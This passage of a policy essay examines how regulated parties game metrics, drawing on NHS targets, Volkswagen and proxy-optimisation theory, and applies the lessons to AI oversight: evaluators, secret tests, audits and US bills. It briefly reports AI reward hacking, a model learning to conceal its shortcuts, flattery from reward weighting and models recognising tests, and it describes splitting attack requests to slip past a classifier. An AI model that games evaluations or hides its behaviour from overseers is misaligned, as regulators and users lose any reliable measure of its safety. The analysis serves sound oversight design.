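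Meanwhile, the overall pass rate has risen from 74 to 88 percent. A regulator that still trusts its test will probably conclude that systems have become safer. If the test worked as before, an 88 percent pass rate would mean that only 2.5 percent of systems were unsafe, down from 20 percent. The regulator would then expect an average of 0.25 unsafe systems among the 88 it approved, but there are actually 16.

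### What the regulator does next

A regulator that adjusts its rules in small steps would reasonably respond to this apparent success by reducing oversight. It might inspect less often, or offer faster approval to developers with good records. English health policy did this under the name "earned autonomy", which gave organisations with high scores more freedom from oversight. If companies game their scores, the regulator gives the lightest supervision to those that are best at passing the tests.

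Suppose the faster process attracts twice as many systems the next year, in the same proportions. The regulator now approves 32 unsafe systems instead of 16, and its pass rate is still 88 percent.

Gaming also makes honest developers look worse. Their unsafe systems fail the test nine times out of ten, while those of developers who game it fail only twice out of ten. Some honest developers will conclude that they have to game the test too. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, the observation that bad money drives out good.

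Accidents should eventually correct the mistake, but they may take a long time to happen. If each unsafe system has a 5 percent chance of causing a visible accident in a year, there is a 44 percent chance that the first 16 cause none that year. When an accident happens, a regulator that believes nearly all approved systems are safe may attribute it to bad luck.

The regulator may also make the test stricter, which can backfire. Suppose that 80 of 100 systems are safe and 20 are unsafe. A higher pass mark cuts the pass rate of safe systems from 90 to 80 percent, but that of unsafe systems only from 80 to 78 percent, because their developers prepare for the new mark. The regulator now rejects eight more safe systems but, on average, only 0.4 more unsafe ones. The unsafe share of approved systems rises from 18 to almost 20 percent.

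Adjusting targets step by step can itself create a reason to game them. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a factory director who greatly exceeded the plan would face a much harder one the next year. Sensible directors beat the plan by a little and hid their spare capacity. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect. An AI regulator that tightened its limits whenever companies did well would give them the same reason to hold back.

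### English hospitals: real gains and real cheating

None of this shows that targets usually fail. From 2001 the English government rated NHS organisations from zero to three stars, using about 50 kinds of target. The government published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. Critics called the system "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved sharply. The share of emergency department patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but by 2003 even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent in that time.

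Bevan and Hood also document plenty of gaming:

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival.
- One hospital trust put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, to meet a target for admitting patients to a bed.
- A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

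In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had been. Nobody systematically audited the data, and most evidence of gaming emerged by chance from particular inquiries. Bevan and Hood concluded that they could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, but Scotland did not adopt England's ratings or its threats to managers' jobs. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) used Scotland to estimate how England's hospital waiting lists would have changed without these measures. They found that the policy cut the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20 percent, and the number waiting a year or more by about 60 percent.

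That study could not examine side effects, but *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) did. It estimated that the policy shortened the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only 10 percent of patients exceed, by 55 days. Admissions from the waiting list rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland, with no sign that hospitals treated fewer emergencies or sent patients home sooner. Death rates within 30 days of admission did not rise, and they fell for heart attack patients.

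The study also found some manipulation. Hospitals could suspend patients from the waiting list or remove them, and these patients did not count towards the target. For each percentage-point rise in the share of waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit, hospitals admitted just under 1 percent more patients, but they also suspended about 2 percent more and removed nearly 3 percent more.

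This is good evidence that much of the improvement was real. The researchers counted the days from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, so a hospital could not shorten the count by suspending someone. But the data covered only patients who were eventually admitted, which excluded anyone removed from the list and never treated, and death rates would not reveal harm like that in the eye clinic. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of quality are crude.

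The policy had several advantages. Patients complained about the long waits themselves, so the indicator was close to the goal. The government announced its stricter targets years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise, and gave them more money. In the square-root example, extra money might raise the company's total effort from 10 units to 14. If it puts nine into measured work and five into the rest, true safety rises from 5 to 6.7, even though all the new effort has gone into measured work.

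### When pushing on a proxy still helps

Mathematicians have worked out some conditions under which a proxy remains useful when heavily optimized. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy *M* as the true goal *G* plus an error, then study what happens to *G* as the minimum accepted value of *M* rises.

The answer depends partly on how common extreme errors are. Human height has a light tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, because a few people are thousands of times richer than average.

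If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, which has a light tail, then among cases that clear a very high bar *m*:

average goal ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be high when the goal is low. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the average goal is about 0.8 times the bar, so raising the bar still produces better results. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" case. The correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scorers, so their order means little, but as a group they are still better than the lower scorers.

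Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error. For example, if *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier in the formula is −0.25, so a higher bar selects worse cases. This could happen if the companies with the least safe systems gamed the test most, since the error would then be largest where safety was lowest.

Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous because they make an extremely high score more likely to come from a huge error than from real quality. If the error is unrelated to the goal, raising the required score eventually stops helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and show that the average value of the goal then falls towards zero as the required score rises. With one choice of numbers, doubling an already high required score cuts that average to a quarter.

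The type of gaming therefore matters as well as the amount. An ambulance service that records eight and a half minutes as just under eight understates its response time by about half a minute. Volkswagen's software could hide emissions of up to 40 times the limit. A target can probably remain useful despite a good deal of cheating like the ambulance service's, but not much like Volkswagen's.

Majka and El-Mhamdi leave out adversaries, so their conditions do not cover the situation Campbell described, in which people change their behaviour once they know the rule. The conditions are also hard to check. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can measure the error for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal mathematically. They conclude that developers can't know in advance when further training will start to do harm, so training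 needs a limit set on principle.

Their argument establishes the uncertainty better than the danger. They consider the harmful case a plausible default because an AI system can go wrong in many ways its training objective doesn't cover, but they don't show how large those errors are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious and points out that not every proxy becomes harmful under pressure. It recommends validating a proxy under the pressures it will face, because a correlation in ordinary conditions is limited evidence. For a safety test, that would mean checking it on systems whose developers have tried hard to pass it.

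### Is AI harder to regulate this way?

AI systems can adapt to their tests during training without anyone intending it, as Google's accidental training run showed.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents and prove, under their assumptions, that an agent will put too little effort into any quality its evaluation leaves out. They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 things to check, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. A tester who can check three things per tool covers 55 percent of the first total and 6 percent of the second.

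This argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and it assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs. That assumption may not hold if AI systems do much of the testing. Some of the unchecked combinations will matter far less than others.

Institutions are also slow. New York's state auditors published their review of the hiring law 29 months after enforcement began, which is enough time for an AI developer to replace its models several times.

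Software is much easier to retest than a refinery or an aircraft. A tester can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail and rerun it, without putting anyone at risk. BP could not replay its earlier restarts at Texas City, whereas Anthropic could search about 481 million stored records for incidents it had missed.

Wang and Huang identify another advantage. An employer can't see exactly how a bonus affects a manager's decisions, but a developer can inspect the reward model, the system that scores an AI model's answers during training. They propose an index of how far training distorts each quality:

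distortion = *λ* × (weight in the reward model ÷ true importance) + (1 − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. For a quality that the reward model ignores, only the last part remains. If *λ* is 0.5 and the reward model weights pleasing the user at twice its true importance, the index is 1.5 for pleasing the user and 0.5 for anything unmeasured. The developer can then predict flattery before releasing the model. But somebody must still decide the true importance, and estimating *λ* means comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which is difficult if the agent recognises tests.

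Easy retesting helps only if the new test is different from the old one. Running a gamed test 1,000 times removes luck from the result but not the gaming. Bevan and Hood give an example of how knowing about a test can change its result. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on death rates, later applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if the check had existed at the time, with a published threshold, he would probably have kept his patients' death rate below it.

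Developers can train a model on any test they have seen, so regulators and independent evaluators need tests that developers haven't seen and access to the version that people use. The Chatbot Arena case suggests that with both, they can discover a problem much faster than investigators did in the older industries. Otherwise, the ease of retesting mainly benefits developers, who can keep adjusting a model until it passes.

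## Prescriptive rules, outcome metrics and safety cases compared

A regulator can tell an AI company what to install, judge it by its results, or make it argue that its system is safe. It can also require the company to plan for risks and follow its own plan, as the main American state laws on frontier AI do. Companies can game all of these rules, but some kinds of gaming are much easier to catch than others.

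### Where each rule intervenes

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. A prescriptive rule targets the work itself, for example by requiring a meat plant to use a particular kind of steriliser. An outcome metric targets the result, such as the amount of bacteria in the finished meat. A management-based rule targets planning, by requiring the plant to work out how its meat could become contaminated and write its own procedures to prevent this.

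The US government added rules of this last kind for meat in 1996. Its inspectors already checked carcasses in the plants by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. The new rules require each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each point. When the plant exceeds a limit, it has to find and fix the cause. The plant chooses the limits itself and needs no advance approval, but inspectors can read its records and take their own samples.

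Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation can work well when firms differ from one another and regulators find it hard to monitor results. Results are clearly hard to monitor in the case of catastrophic AI risk. The approach also leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks, which is attractive when only the developer understands its model well. Its main drawback is that nobody can say exactly what "good management" is, so regulators have to get involved at several stages.

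Regulators that require safety plans also have to check them. In 1992 OSHA began requiring firms that handle dangerous chemicals, including oil companies, to analyse what could go wrong and follow procedures to prevent it. BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, and in the 13 years between, OSHA had carried out only one planned inspection of its process safety.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws are largely management-based because each company writes its own safety framework. Under a safety case, the company must also show why its procedures make the system safe enough.

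### One hacking model under four rules

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that can find and exploit flaws in computer networks. Security staff could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break in.

A prescriptive rule might require a classifier that screens every request for signs of hacking. A company could install one but set it so leniently that it blocks almost nothing. The classifier could also screen each request separately, so that an attacker who splits a break-in into 20 harmless-looking steps gets through. An inspector would miss these flaws by only checking that the classifier exists, but would soon find them by sending it 1,000 hacking requests, some of them split into steps.

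Under an outcome metric, the company might face a penalty if criminals used its model in more than five confirmed break-ins a year. The easiest way to comply would be to look less closely, for example by keeping fewer records. Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used, so they couldn't correct the count. But the regulator could stage mock attacks on its own computers through ordinary customer accounts. If it staged 50 and the company noticed ten, the company would probably be catching about a fifth of misuse. From four confirmed break-ins, the regulator could estimate about 20 in all, or more if criminals hide better than its testers.

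Under a management-based rule, the company would set its own limits. It might decide to suspend any account that triggers 100 warnings in a day, a number hardly any attacker would reach, and then show inspectors that no account reached it all year. That record should make inspectors suspicious, because accounts would sometimes reach a useful limit. Inspectors could also compare the limit with those of other companies, but this fails if the companies have copied one another.

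A safety case would require the company to argue that releasing the model would not significantly increase successful break-ins. The company could give the model an hour for each test attack, when a determined criminal would pay to run it for a week, and build a careful argument on the results. A reviewer would have to notice the time limit, understand why it matters and repeat the test with more time to expose the problem.

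| | Prescriptive rule | Outcome metric | Management-based rule | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a company can game | The wording, or the quality of what it installs | What counts as harm, and how hard it looks | Its own limits and records | The claim and the choice of evidence |
| What gaming costs the company | Often the price of real equipment | Little, if victims can't trace the harm | Mostly staff time | Mostly staff time |
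| How outsiders detect it | Testing the equipment | Measuring the harm independently | Comparing records with what staff really do | Challenging the argument with full access to the evidence |
| What the regulator learns | Whether a safeguard is in place | Whether known harm is rising or falling | Which risks the company has considered | Why the company thinks the system is safe |
| Expertise the regulator needs | A lot to write the rule, less to inspect | Measurement and statistics | Enough to judge a plan | Close to the developer's own |

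Prescriptive rules are the easiest for inspectors to check, but they go out of date as technology changes. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, another example in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, added a royalty to the price of digital music recorders. Congress expected people to record on digital tape, and the Act's definitions excluded music stored on computer hard drives. The Rio, an early MP3 player, copied files only from a hard drive. An appeals court acknowledged that exempting the Rio would make the Act largely ineffective, but decided that the wording required it. The Act had become obsolete in less than six years. The same could happen to a rule requiring classifiers if people started running powerful models on their own computers, where they could turn the classifier off.

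A safety case can adapt to a new technology because the company has to write a new argument for it. But a regulator that lacks the expertise to find a weak step in the argument will learn little beyond the company's ability to write persuasively, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

### What performance standards leave out

Outcome metrics have long been well regarded because they let each firm find the cheapest way to reach the goal. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) that their supposed superiority is still largely theoretical. Firms can cheat, as Volkswagen did, or meet the standard in a way that suits them but does little to serve its purpose. Flexible standards don't necessarily reduce conflict either, since businesses and environmental groups have often sued the EPA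 over its emissions standards.

Coglianese also warns of tunnel vision, in which firms meet a standard for one goal at the expense of another. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also had trouble opening them, so some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers. The first standard for air bags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that met it created additional risks for children and smaller adults.

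A limit on break-ins could have a similar effect. The company could meet it by refusing all security questions, including those from hospital staff trying to repair their own network. Some staff might then switch to a model with no safeguards.

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) wants governments to compare performance-based standards with the alternatives, including how they would enforce each one. He does not rule out using performance-based standards.

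### How little a clean record proves

Outcome metrics work best for harms that are frequent and visible. If human drivers would have caused 100 injury crashes over the distance a robotaxi company covered, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 20 either way, so a company with 20 crashes is clearly safer than human drivers, provided it counted them honestly.

Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a careful AI company has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a careless one has a 5 percent chance. A regulator initially thinks a particular company is equally likely to be either, and then three years pass without a catastrophe:

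- A careful company would have three clean years with probability 0.999³, or 99.7 percent.
- A careless company would have them with probability 0.95³, or 85.7 percent.

probability that the company is careful = 99.7 / (99.7 + 85.7) = 54 percent

The regulator's confidence has risen only from 50 to 54 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 59 clean years. Watching five companies instead of one would raise it to 68 percent after three years, assuming the five are either all careful or all careless.

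A common rule of thumb gives a similar answer without assuming two types of company. After *n* years with no accidents, the regulator can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. To show that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year, it would need about 3,000 years without an accident. A developer will have replaced its model long before then, and the old model's record is weak evidence of how safe a more capable one will be.

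Penalties also work less well for catastrophes. If a company worth $200 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of compensation gives it too little reason to be careful. Regulators can count near misses instead of catastrophes, but the company usually supplies the figures. For rare disasters, a regulator therefore has to rely heavily on plans, arguments and tests, and on safeguards that make these harder to game.

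### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator measures safety without sharing the company's interest in a good result. The evidence that outside evaluation helps is fairly strong. On-road emissions tests by outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports that the company had missed or left out.

But an evaluator may depend on the company for money and access. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one evaluator's review. If the company can privately commission reviews from five evaluators who judge independently, the chance that at least one passes the model is 67 percent, and the company can publish only that review. Publishing the best of 27 leaderboard scores is the same kind of selective reporting. Requiring the company to publish every review it commissions would remove most of the benefit.

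Governments could do the testing themselves. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argues that private evaluators are more agile than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to a proposal by OpenAI, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. The case for private evaluators would be stronger if there were dozens of companies to examine. The Institute's paper also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

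### Unseen and rotating tests

Evaluators can keep their tests secret and replace them regularly so that companies can't train models on the questions. Leaked questions have already made some benchmark scores unreliable, but there is much less evidence on how well secret tests stay reliable over time. In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco call withheld and frequently updated tests necessary but expect them to decay too.

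Evaluators often run secret tests on the AI company's servers, where the questions can end up in its records. Keeping the questions secret also prevents other researchers from finding faulty ones.

Changing the test makes scores harder to compare. If last year's model scored 70 on the old test and this year's model scores 70 on the new one, those scores alone don't show whether the model improved. But evaluators can run last year's model on the new test. If it scores 60, the new model is ten points better on questions that neither had seen. Schools can't do this, because last year's pupils have moved to the next grade or left.

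### Several indicators instead of one

Campbell hoped that using several indicators, each known to be imperfect, would ease the problem, but he noted that the management researcher V. F. Ridgway doubted it. Ridgway had argued in 1956 that people judged on several measures still have to decide how much weight to give each. English hospitals gamed several of their many targets, which gives his doubts some support.

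Adding indicators helps most when a company can't improve one dishonestly without making another worse. Gasser and colleagues call this "metrics pluralism". For hiring software, they suggest separate measures of whether it picks suitable people, whether it selects groups at equal rates, and whether its results hold for different sets of applicants. The revised standard for medicine containers works the same way, since a lid that nobody can open passes the test for children but fails the one for adults.

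Combining the measures into a single score removes much of this protection. Suppose a regulator gives 80 percent of the weight to the share of attacks that a model blocks and 20 percent to the share of legitimate security questions that it answers. A model that refuses everything scores 80 (100 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2). A model that blocks 80 percent of attacks and answers 80 percent of legitimate questions also scores 80. If the regulator required at least 70 percent on each measure, only the second model would pass.

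Some indicators should carry no reward, so that nobody has a reason to distort them. A patient survey showed that English hospitals were overstating how quickly they saw people. Campbell similarly wanted evaluators to collect the views of staff, clients and their families. He wrote that when these views contradict the figures, evaluators should treat the figures as suspect until they understand why. He pointed out that laboratory meters often go wrong, and that scientists usually notice because the reading doesn't fit what they already know.

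This takes time and money, and it gives regulators more discretion. A regulator that wants to claim success can choose whichever indicator looks best.

### Metrics that expire

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date. A benchmark would stop counting unless independent reviewers confirmed that it still measured what it was meant to. Between reviews, regulators would watch for signs of decay:

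- scores suddenly reaching the top of the scale
- shrinking differences between the best models
- benchmark gains that don't match results in the real world
- test questions turning up in training data

The first two signs are ambiguous because they also appear when models really have improved. The third is the most useful, but it requires good information about how models behave after release, which few organisations collect.

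Incremental governance depends on reliable metrics, and these reviews would test whether its metrics are reliable. Gasser and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration as an existing example of rules designed for revision. The agency asks makers of AI medical devices to describe in advance how they will change a device and check the changes. But these plans cover changes to the device, and would not by themselves reveal that the agency's own measure had stopped working.

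The evidence for expiry dates comes mostly from rules that lacked them, such as the American limits on supercomputer exports, which stayed in force for years after they became obsolete. But expiry dates require reviews, and each one gives companies another chance to lobby for a weaker measure. A late review could also leave no measure in force. If the regulator made approvals lapse along with the test they were based on, companies would want the review finished on time, though they might also press for an easy replacement.

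### Audits with access to confidential information

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, as well as testing finished models, auditors examine a company's training processes, use of compute, security and internal decisions, and interview its staff. This could expose the hacking model's lenient classifier or the short time limit in its tests. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, so they have some stake in more auditing.

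They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on what the company says, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about something important. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today might miss a fraud as deliberate as Volkswagen's.

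Audit findings would also lapse when their assumptions no longer held. For example, an audit might conclude that the hacking model is safe to sell because customers can run it for only an hour at a time. If the company lifted that limit, the conclusion would no longer count.

Auditors with deep access must keep much of what they see secret, so the public often gets only a summary and has to trust them. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and creating a body to supervise the auditors. They also worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit turns out to be poor.

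### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about gaming years before outsiders do. Several Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software in 2006, but only to colleagues. With a safe way to tell the regulator, one of them might have ended the fraud before the first car went on sale. The Chemical Safety Board found that some staff at Texas City feared retaliation for reporting safety problems.

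Staff in these cases had useful information, but the cases don't show that legal protection would have persuaded them to share it. A protected employee can still lose friends, promotions and future jobs. Some reports will also be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, so a regulator needs investigators to check them.

Whistleblower protection can't help when nobody at the company knows about the problem. In Google's accidental training run, the model became less likely to mention its shortcuts, though nobody had asked it to conceal them. Employees who believe their system is safe, as many did with the Nimrod, have nothing to report.

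A reporting channel costs little compared with a full audit. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* reports that the bill, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### What the federal bills combine

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Two Democrats and a Republican published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government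 block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | The government must approve a model before release | No binding federal safety standards |

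The SAFE AI Act combines the most forms of regulation. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require safety frameworks, which are management-based, and incident reports, which provide an outcome metric. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government's standards could be prescriptive or based on test results, depending on how the regulator writes them.

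The draft would also let CAISI require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to stay within them. These limits resemble the meat plants' limits, and a company could game them by choosing a measure of capability that rises slowly. Anthropic and METR had difficulty deciding whether AI had doubled the pace of research, which suggests that such limits would be hard to check.

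The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and outside verification. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which would require developers to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks and to report critical incidents to the government. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The MONITOR Act relies mostly on a single decision, whether to approve a model before release. An application for approval could become a safety case in practice, since the company would have to persuade the approver that its model is safe.

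Placing government evaluators inside companies would ease some of the problems with access and payment. But government inspectors worked inside meat plants and still missed microbes, because they inspected the meat by sight and smell. Evaluators inside an AI company will need tests that can detect problems the company's own tests miss, and enough independence from the people they work beside to report them.

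Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but see timing as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Any test chosen when the law passed would first apply to models a year and a half newer, so the regulator would have to review its metrics before first using them.
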